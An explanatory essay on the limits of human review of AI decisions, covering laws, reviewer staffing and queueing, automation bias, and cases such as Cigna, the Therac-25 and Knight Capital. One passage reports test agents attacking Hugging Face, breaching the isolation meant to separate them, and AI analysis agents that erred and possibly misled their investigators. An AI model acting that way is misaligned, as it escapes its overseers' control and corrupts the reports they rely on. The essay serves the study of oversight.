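# The limits of human-in-the-loop oversight of AI, and the alternatives: wargaming, testing with novel inputs, and automatic limits

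## What human review of AI decisions is and why it is relied on

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks what an AI system produces, before or after it takes effect. The systems range from software that scores job applicants to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task by themselves, running commands and changing files. Laws on data protection, employment, weapons and AI call for some form of human review, and many companies rely on it even where no law requires it.

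In March 2026 Amazon publicly described a case in which human judgment failed to stop an AI tool's mistake. The tool had given an engineer on the company's retail side wrong advice, which it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that the engineer followed the advice, and that this led to one of several outages on its shopping website and app within a week. AI had written none of the code involved, and the advice affected the website only because the engineer, who was free to ignore it, acted on it.

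### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Human oversight of this cycle can take three forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or review each decision or action before it takes effect, as when a bank employee signs off every loan refusal that the software recommends. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as the operator of an automated air-defence battery might. With a human over the loop, people set the system's goals and limits and review its overall results rather than individual decisions, as when a manager sets the threshold of a fraud filter and reads its monthly figures.

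These labels describe a person's position but not how much influence that person has. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe jobs that consist of approving decisions a computer has already made, and they argue that such an approver adds only "a veneer of human oversight". Even the position can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, if a human inspector rejects bad products at the end of an automated production line, management can document the same work as a human overseeing a separate machine or as a single system with a human in the loop.

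The distinction between oversight and control helps clarify what a human reviewer can do. Oversight means watching and judging what a system does, while control means being able to change the outcome. Manheim and Homewood draw on Cullen and Brennan's research on company boards, which separated the capacity to start, constrain or end an action from the monitoring of what others do. Manheim and Homewood add a difference of timing. Control works before or during operation and prevents failures. Oversight comes afterwards or at the level of policy, where it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. An appeals process for applicants rejected by an algorithm is oversight in this sense, because it can reverse a refusal only after the refusal has been in effect, perhaps for weeks.

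Some oversight aims to prevent harm, which requires some control over the system. A detector may alert staff when a system's behaviour looks abnormal, but the alert prevents nothing unless someone can then halt or correct the system. A human in the loop who is free to refuse has control over each action. A human on the loop has control only if they can step in before the harm occurs. An auditor who reads last month's logs has oversight of the actions recorded there but no control over them.

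### What a reviewer needs in order to matter

To change an outcome, a reviewer needs evidence, time, competence, authority, and a way to stop or reverse the action. If any one of these is missing, the review may have no effect.

Evidence means information, other than the output itself, that a reviewer can judge the output against. If Amazon's tool displayed only its advice, without the wiki text behind it or the date of that text, the engineer could not have noticed the problem without going to look for it. Manheim and Homewood compare the aids a reviewer needs to a car's speedometer, which measures speed better than the driver's senses can. For an AI system, the equivalents are tools that explain an output and records of how the system works and what it has done.

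The time a reviewer needs depends on the case, and may range from a few seconds for a misspelt address to more than an afternoon for a dismissal. A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the AI system. They have to know roughly what goes into the system, how its parts interact and how it responds when conditions change, because otherwise they can see a failure and not recognise it. Manheim and Homewood make the same point about auditing logs, which is only as useful as the auditor's ability to work out what happened.

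Reviewers' authority depends partly on their rank and partly on what happens to them when they use it. In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that workplaces tend to penalise the person who overrides the system. She gives little evidence of how common this is, though the claim is plausible because colleagues can see the delay an override causes but not the harm it prevents. She also cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having another AI do the grading.

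Last, the reviewer needs a working way to stop or undo the action. A bad software change can often be rolled back within minutes, but a dismissed worker may get the job back only after months, and a missile strike cannot be undone. The harder an action is to reverse, the more important it is for the reviewer to catch errors beforehand.

### What review is expected to supply

People who call for human review usually want several things from it. The most obvious is error correction, since a person may notice when the machine is wrong. This works only to the extent that the person's mistakes differ from the machine's.

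Reviewers are also expected to supply context that the data lacks. For example, an attendance record may mark a worker as absent without leave when the worker was in hospital, and a supervisor who knows this can point it out. Better scoring software could not have detected the hospital stay, because it was never in the data.

Human review also provides someone to hold responsible for a decision, and it shows respect for the people affected, who may want someone to hear their side as well as a correct result. A signature on a form is enough to make someone responsible, even if they did not read it, but errors get corrected only if somebody reads the form. An organisation can therefore have a review process that only assigns legal responsibility. IBM has called this danger "liability laundering", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans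 stop paying attention*.

### What the main rules require

Legislators have written human review into law in quite different ways, and only some of them put a person at each decision.

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", requires human review of some decisions to fire or discipline workers. It became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described it as barring employers from relying solely on AI systems for these decisions. The law is stricter than that description. Whenever an employer relies "primarily" on an automated decision system's output to fire or discipline a worker, a person must corroborate the output using the information behind it or other material, such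 as personnel records or witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that the system was the primary basis for the decision and that a human corroborated its output.

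So the California reviewer must find evidence, and simply agreeing with the output on the screen does not count. Because of the word "primarily", an employer who treats the score as one consideration among several would seem to escape these duties. The sanctions are modest. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the Act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue for damages. A collective bargaining agreement can waive the Act if it does so explicitly.

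Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still provide human intervention on request and let people state their view and contest the result. A company can therefore comply by involving a person in each decision before it is made or, in these two cases, by having a person available afterwards for those who ask.

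Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to escape the rule by having an employee click through the results. European data protection authorities narrowed this loophole in 2018 with guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture does not qualify. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it further in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the formal choice.

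Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly regulates design. It requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, without enough independent checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither article specifies how much time the reviewer should have.

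A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14, which does not generally require a person to approve every output of a high-risk system. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. For these systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law on policing, migration, border control or asylum treats that requirement as disproportionate.

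None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and the later one is for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Companies will need the extra time to settle what effective oversight means. McClune complains that nobody has explained how to meet the duty or enforce it. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes without evidence that oversight works, and that it leaves standards bodies to define oversight.

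The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each strike, though it is often read that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons under conditions. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and the directive requires realistic testing. Most of this is human judgment over the loop, meaning that people assess the type of weapon and the circumstances of its use. Even if the directive required approval for each strike, operators could still use a weapon mistakenly, since, as Manheim and Homewood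 point out, having a human in the loop does not prevent this.

The two EU laws and the directive set no minimum share of errors that the human reviewer must catch. A company can meet the wording of all three without ever measuring what share its reviewers catch.

### Reliance and doubt at Amazon

Accounts differ on how Amazon responded to the March outages. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's technology, had written to staff about a new review rule. More senior engineers would reportedly have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says this is false and that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, nonetheless presents the added reviews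 as fact and recommends senior review of any AI-assisted change that could affect revenue, compliance or customers.

Other reporting makes it likely that Amazon tightened review to some extent. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell conceded that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store, meaning that he wanted review partly because it slows people down. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, which required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Such a rule could be consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied to all changes, whether or not AI was involved. The narrower claim, about sign-off for AI-assisted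 work by junior staff, rests on an email that the Financial Times described and Amazon disputes.

Amazon puts less emphasis on the reviewer in its explanation of the outage. It blames both user error and its own systems, which let the error spread further than it should have. GeekWire reported that Amazon similarly attributed an earlier, limited disruption of one cloud service in December 2025 to a user's mistake in configuring access controls, not to a flaw in its AI coding tool.

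Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, doubts that people can keep reviewing carefully when they have to approve actions repeatedly. Human-in-the-loop review "isn't necessarily the gold standard", he told The Register, as reported by The Next Web. He compares reviewers to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, answers fewer and eventually misses a real emergency. He says people who approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. This prediction rests on his judgment as an experienced engineer and on the analogy, not on measurements of reviewers. Instead of approval at every step, he wants a named person to remain accountable for whatever an agent does, and each agent to act under its own identity in the logs.

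Other large vendors have moved in the same direction. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, has described a shift in cyber defence from people leading the work, to people in the loop, to AI leading it under human oversight. Amazon and Google both sell AI agents, which are less attractive to customers if they have to wait for permission. Both companies therefore have a commercial interest in questioning human approval, though their doubts may be correct.

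Brandwine's argument is not a case against every review that Amazon reportedly introduced. The term "human in the loop" covers both an engineer who examines a colleague's documented change to the checkout system and an employee who clicks "approve" on an agent's hundredth command of the day. The engineer has a written account of the change and presumably the authority to refuse it, while the employee may have little of either. But Brandwine objects to repetition, and two reviews for every change across 335 systems will also involve a lot of it.

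## Working out whether reviewers can keep up

An organisation can work out how repetitive a review process will be before it hires anyone. It needs to know how many items will reach the reviewers each hour, how many minutes a careful review takes, and how long a person needs to stop the system once something goes wrong. It can use the first two figures to calculate how many reviewers a human-in-the-loop process needs. The third matters most for a human on the loop.

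### The number of reviewers

The staffing formula is:

reviewers needed = items per hour × minutes per item ÷ 60 ÷ target utilisation

Utilisation is the share of working time that a reviewer spends reviewing. Multiplying the number of items that arrive each hour by the minutes each takes to review gives the hourly workload in minutes. Dividing that by 60 gives the number of reviewers needed if they all worked without a break. Dividing again by a target utilisation below 100% raises that number enough to give each reviewer some free time.

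Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 1,000 actions an hour, such as refunds and account changes. The company sends 10% of them to a reviewer, and each review takes 3 minutes. Those 100 reviews take 300 minutes of work every hour, which occupies 5 people with no slack. To keep reviewers busy only 80% of the time, the company needs 6.25 people, so 7 in practice. If the agents run day and night, each of those 7 positions needs more than four employees on 40-hour weeks, or about 30 people in all before allowing for holidays and sickness.

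Suppose that after a mistake the company decides a person must approve every action, but hires no more reviewers. The same 5 reviewers have 18,000 seconds an hour between them for 1,000 items, which leaves 18 seconds per item, a tenth of the original 3 minutes. To keep the 3 minutes, the company would need 50 reviewers at 100% utilisation, or 63 at 80%.

The result depends heavily on the number of minutes per item. Logs of existing reviewers' times are the most convenient source, but they understate how long careful review takes if those reviewers are rushing. It is better to time a few competent people with no queue, on a mix of easy and hard items, while they look up the evidence and write down their reasons. The figure for items per hour should come from the busiest hours, since a daily average hides the peaks.

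### Why reviewers need slack

Five people for 300 minutes of work an hour looks like a balanced arrangement, but it fails because items arrive irregularly. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save those minutes for the rush at eleven. Queueing theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with waiting lines, shows how much delay this causes. For a single reviewer, the simplest model gives:

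mean time in system = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the number of items that arrive per hour and μ (mu) is the number that the reviewer can complete per hour. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that the result already contains both the wait and the review itself. A reviewer who needs 3 minutes per item can complete 20 an hour, which gives these averages:

| Items arriving per hour | Utilisation | Mean time until decision | Part spent waiting |
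|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 57 minutes |

Increasing arrivals from 18 to 19 items an hour doubles the delay. At 20, the backlog grows without limit, so the formula no longer gives an answer. If items arrived exactly 3 minutes apart and each took exactly 3 minutes, none would wait, so the whole delay comes from irregularity. A course text from Eindhoven University of Technology describes the "sometimes devastating consequences of randomness" in arrivals and service times.

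The formula holds only under the assumptions listed in *M/M/1 Model*, a teaching note from the National University of Singapore. Items arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. There is one reviewer, the queue can grow to any length, and the supply of possible items is unlimited.

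Real waits are shorter than this model predicts if review times vary less than it assumes, and longer if agents send requests in bursts, as when an overnight job delivers 200 at once. Sharing a queue also shortens waits. With five reviewers sharing a queue at 95% utilisation, an item takes about 14 minutes on average to get through the queue and review, compared with 60 for a reviewer working alone. In the invented company, where 100 items arrive each hour, a team of five would fall further and further behind. A sixth person brings the average wait below 2 minutes, and a seventh to about half a minute. The model's least realistic assumption is that people work at the same speed however long the queue gets.

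Waiting for review can do harm when the action is urgent. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that human review of security fixes can give attackers the advantage. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. On these figures, a fix can wait an hour for review but not a day, so the article's evidence supports hiring enough reviewers at least as well as it supports removing them. That would change if the average fell below an hour, as the tracker projects for later in 2026.

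### Actions completed before anyone can step in

A person on the loop has a different problem, since the system does not wait for them. The damage depends on how much the system does in the meantime:

actions completed = action rate × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose the invented company stops requiring approval and has one employee watch a dashboard instead. The agents carry out about 17 actions a minute. If the employee takes 2 minutes to notice a run of wrong refunds, 5 to find out which agent is responsible and 1 to shut it off, the agents complete about 133 actions in those 8 minutes. The company can probably reverse 133 refunds. If the agents worked a hundred times faster, they would complete more than 13,000 actions in the same 8 minutes.

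Military writers describe decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The Cipher Brief's article notes that AI can shorten the first two steps almost to nothing, but that the whole loop still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the person and the machine separate loops, possibly running at very different speeds, and looks for failures where one passes information to the other. In its worked example, an AI tool recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The tool may revise its recommendation too often, or the controller may need too long to understand it. After several such experiences, the controller may start to ignore the tool or follow it without understanding it. The example was prompted by a real incident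 in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. The tool itself is hypothetical, so the example cannot show how often either response happens.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, showed how expensive the delay can be on August 1, 2012. Its automated order router was much simpler than a current AI agent, but the people watching it were in the same position. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after the customer's order had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.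 Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Staff could have noticed the error before trading began, because an internal system sent 97 e-mails pointing to it between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that the position might be breaching, and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. They therefore spent most of the 45 minutes understanding the problem.

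While the router was still trading, Knight's employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers on which it worked, but those servers then began making the same error. Estimates of how long people need to respond should therefore allow for failed attempts. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013). Even a correct response within one minute would have come after about 90,000 trades, so only an automatic halt could have kept the error small.

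Delay becomes a bigger problem as organisations run more agents at once, because the agents take more actions in total while the person's delay stays at 8 minutes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems.

### What reviewers do when they fall behind

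The queueing model assumes that an overloaded reviewer keeps working at the usual pace while the backlog grows, but real people find ways to clear it. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect military decision-makers to improvise when they cannot slow the flow of recommendations. Some will bundle many recommendations into a single approval and lose sight of what each one contains. Others will defer to the machine and skip required checks. They may also change the system's settings without permission so that it, for example, shows them less information or decides more cases by itself. The organisation can still report that it has a human in the loop, even though the machine now makes most of the decisions. Hill and Gerras argue mainly from psychology and analogy, but former employees of the American health insurer Cigna have described both bundling and deference at the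 company.

The investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that a Cigna algorithm compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Former employees said company doctors then signed denials of the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time. Internal documents showed over 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

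At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At 3 minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, enough to keep about 44 doctors busy full time for the two months. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that period. Even if she had spent every working hour on them, she would have had only about 10 seconds for each. That volume ruled out a proper review, and Cigna could see this from the monthly scorecards it sent its medical directors of the cases they had handled.

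Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

An employer that demands speed can get rushed reviews even when it has enough reviewers for the workload. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an AI system Israel reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza, who spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that pace, even a hundred targets would take little more than half an hour, so a shortage of hours does not explain the hurry. The Cipher Brief's article, which relies on reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, points to extreme pressure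 on operators to strike quickly.

### When there is too much to read

People who review a system's actions afterwards are under no pressure to approve them in time, but they still have to read the records. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days.

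At a minute each, those messages and files would take one person about 1,170 hours to read, or nearly seven months of full-time work. Nine or ten people would have had to read nonstop to follow them as they appeared, and more at the busiest times. A minute is optimistic, because the total included about 6,000 files and many of the messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without their context.

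The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Even a transcript of one million tokens contains about 750,000 words of English. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read it, and 65,000 hours to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

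Wijk and colleagues therefore left much of the reading to other AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people struggled to spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had misled them deliberately, but they still considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time they had. An organisation that plans to use AI readers still needs people to check their work, and the staffing formula applies to those checks too.

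### Whether careful review uses up the saving

If reviewers take as long as they need, their work may cost as much as the automation saves. Before Cigna introduced its system, having a nurse and then a doctor process a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company found it less expensive to pay the cheaper claims.

In a preprint about policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that the problem is worse for general-purpose AI, which produces analysis in ordinary prose. They accept that review can work for a narrow tool such as a risk score, because the officer adds context without redoing the calculation. But a reviewer can find a mistake in an AI-written summary of the evidence, they say, only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out, so the reviewer either didn't need the summary or has to do the whole job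 again. The Cipher Brief's article describes the same dilemma for reviewers of AI-generated target lists.

This argument is too sweeping, because some errors are much easier to check for than to avoid. An officer can confirm in seconds that a quoted sentence appears in a witness statement. But the officer has to read all the statements to confirm that the summary leaves out nothing important. So the time a careful reviewer can save depends on which errors matter.

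When reviewers can't keep up, the usual response is to review fewer items. Suppose a police officer needs 20 minutes to write a report and 15 to check one written by AI. Checking every report saves 5 minutes per report, or a quarter of the work. Checking one report in ten takes an average of 1.5 minutes per report and saves 18.5, more than nine-tenths of the work. But errors in the other nine reports go through. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in what they read, checking a random tenth of the reports stops only 8% of all errors. If the force can identify the riskiest tenth, and those reports contain half of the errors, the same amount of checking stops 40%.

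An organisation can also review only the decisions that the people affected challenge, as the GDPR allows in some cases. This keeps reviewers' workload small partly because few people object. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a denial of this kind. A Maryland physician who appealed over a $350 blood test won only after an outside reviewer examined his records, seven months after the test.

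The Cipher Brief's article favours choosing what to review by its consequences, with different rules for reversible and irreversible actions. Relins and Birks doubt that a police force can tell in advance which items are consequential. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. An AI system that sorts incoming reports may repeatedly rank one type of crime too low, although no single report looks important. Their objection is strongest for text that others will reuse for unforeseen purposes. It is weaker for actions whose effects are clear from the start, such as a $5,000 refund or the deletion of a database, because a simple rule can pick these out by amount or type.

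## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers can miss most errors even when they have all the time they need. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write small Python programs in a laboratory with the help of an AI coding agent. Each person had six tasks, and in two of them the researchers planted an error in the agent's code that the automatic checks did not reveal, such as one that appeared only in an unusual case. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they moved on only once they were satisfied. They found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%.

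Participants who missed an error seldom suspected it. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Successful attempts took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for failed ones, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. More time would not have helped everyone, because some participants ran only general checks or tests that could not have exposed the error, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

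### Why people miss errors they have time to find

One reason is automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that watched the instruments and recommended actions. They missed more of the events the computer failed to point out than people without the computer did. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

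Deferring to a machine is often sensible. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). Automation bias causes harm when the machine is wrong, so a test of reviewers has to include such cases.

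Attention also fades when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) cited Mackworth for the stronger claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Mackworth's watchers still caught most of the double jumps in the second hour, but there were about two dozen an hour, while a control-room operator may wait months for a failure. Bainbridge added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

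Rare errors are harder to find than common ones, even when people are actively searching for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images of cluttered objects, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Most of what an AI agent does is harmless, so the people who review its actions are usually looking for rare errors.

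Seeing an error can make reviewers check carefully again for a while. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When one faultless task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Bainbridge's main worry was loss of skill. Operators who only monitor a process get no practice in running it, so an experienced operator may have become inexperienced by the time the automation fails. The first supervisors of an automated plant have usually run it by hand, but their successors have not. She also pointed out that companies automate a decision because a computer makes it better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that skill matters to reviewers. People who rated themselves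 beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden errors, compared with 39% for intermediate and 57% for advanced programmers, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results don't show that supervising an agent erodes skill, although one person the researchers interviewed beforehand said her coding was getting rusty because AI wrote everything.

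The last of these problems is habituation, which arises when alarms are frequent and nearly all false. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of computer security warnings, which found that people may pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. Approval fatigue is the equivalent for requests that need a yes or no.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, responded to many kinds of fault by waiting for its operator to confirm that treatment should continue. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses.

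The machine paused when it detected a fault that it classed as minor. The operator could then resume treatment with the same settings by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, describes the testimony of an operator involved in one of the accidents. She said she had become insensitive to malfunctions because there were so many and most had nothing to do with patient safety. She also said her training had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

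On March 21, 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the radiation therapy machine stopped moments after the operator started a treatment. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of the 202 she had requested. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help, but she could neither see nor hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She pressed "P", as she normally did, and the machine stopped again with the same message. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and that he died of complications five months later.

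Habit explains why the operator pressed the key so quickly, but an alert operator might well have done the same, because the screen indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. A sheet on the machine described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer later testified that this meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The machine had also burned the patient once before the operator had any decision to make, so refusing to continue could only have prevented further harm. *Accident Accounts*, a history of the case, reports that eight months earlier, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the operator pressed "P" four times after the screen indicated that no dose had been given.

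The manufacturer had weakened another check. Operators set up the treatment by hand in the treatment room and then typed the values at the console, and the machine compared the two. When operators complained that the typing took too long, the manufacturer let them copy the data by pressing the return key, which left little of the independent check.

In an opinion article for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, uses the Therac-25 to argue that it is a design failure to have a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions. He writes that operators restarted the machine "dozens or hundreds of times a day". The therapist's figure of 40 supports dozens but not hundreds. The case still supports his broader point, though the operators lacked evidence as well as attention.

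### Why the approval rate proves little

Approval rates don't show whether reviewers catch errors, but a company checking whether its reviewers are paying attention will probably look at them first, because its software already records them. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. One stops all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones. The other stops 30 harmless requests that look unfamiliar and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but their detection rates are 100% and zero.

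The relationship is:

approval rate = 1 − [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of requests that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If 1% of requests are dangerous, raising the detection rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The approval rate otherwise depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. A high approval rate may therefore mean that reviewers are careless or that the system rarely does anything wrong.

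Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115.

### How to run a seeded-error test

To measure the detection rate, an organisation has to know which items are wrong. The simplest way to know this is to insert some wrong items deliberately.

The seeded errors should be mistakes that the system could make. Past incidents, complaints and decisions that were later reversed are good sources. The difficulty of the errors strongly affects the result. In the programming study, participants fixed the hidden error in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. An organisation that seeds only blatant errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It should decide the mix of errors before the test and report each kind separately, especially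 the kinds that would do the most harm.

A seeded item must look like a real one, and so must the records behind it. If a reviewer looks up the customer in a false refund request and finds no such person, the test measures whether reviewers can recognize a test, not whether they catch errors. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of seeded items, and the software must stop a seeded error from taking effect even if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers can know that tests take place, which is fairer to them, as long as they do not know when.

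The seeded errors should arrive at random, so that some come early in a shift and others late, in both quiet and busy hours. Deciding how often they should arrive is harder. If seeded errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers will probably be more alert during the test than they normally are, as Wolfe's results suggest. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Seeding errors less often avoids these problems but makes the test take longer.

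For each seeded error, the organisation records whether the reviewer stopped the item and why. If the seeded error is a wrong refund amount, a reviewer who rejects the refund because the customer's name is misspelt has not noticed the error. The organisation also has to record false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To measure these, an expert can judge a random sample of ordinary items without seeing the reviewers' decisions. The false alarm rate is the share of items the expert judged acceptable that reviewers stopped.

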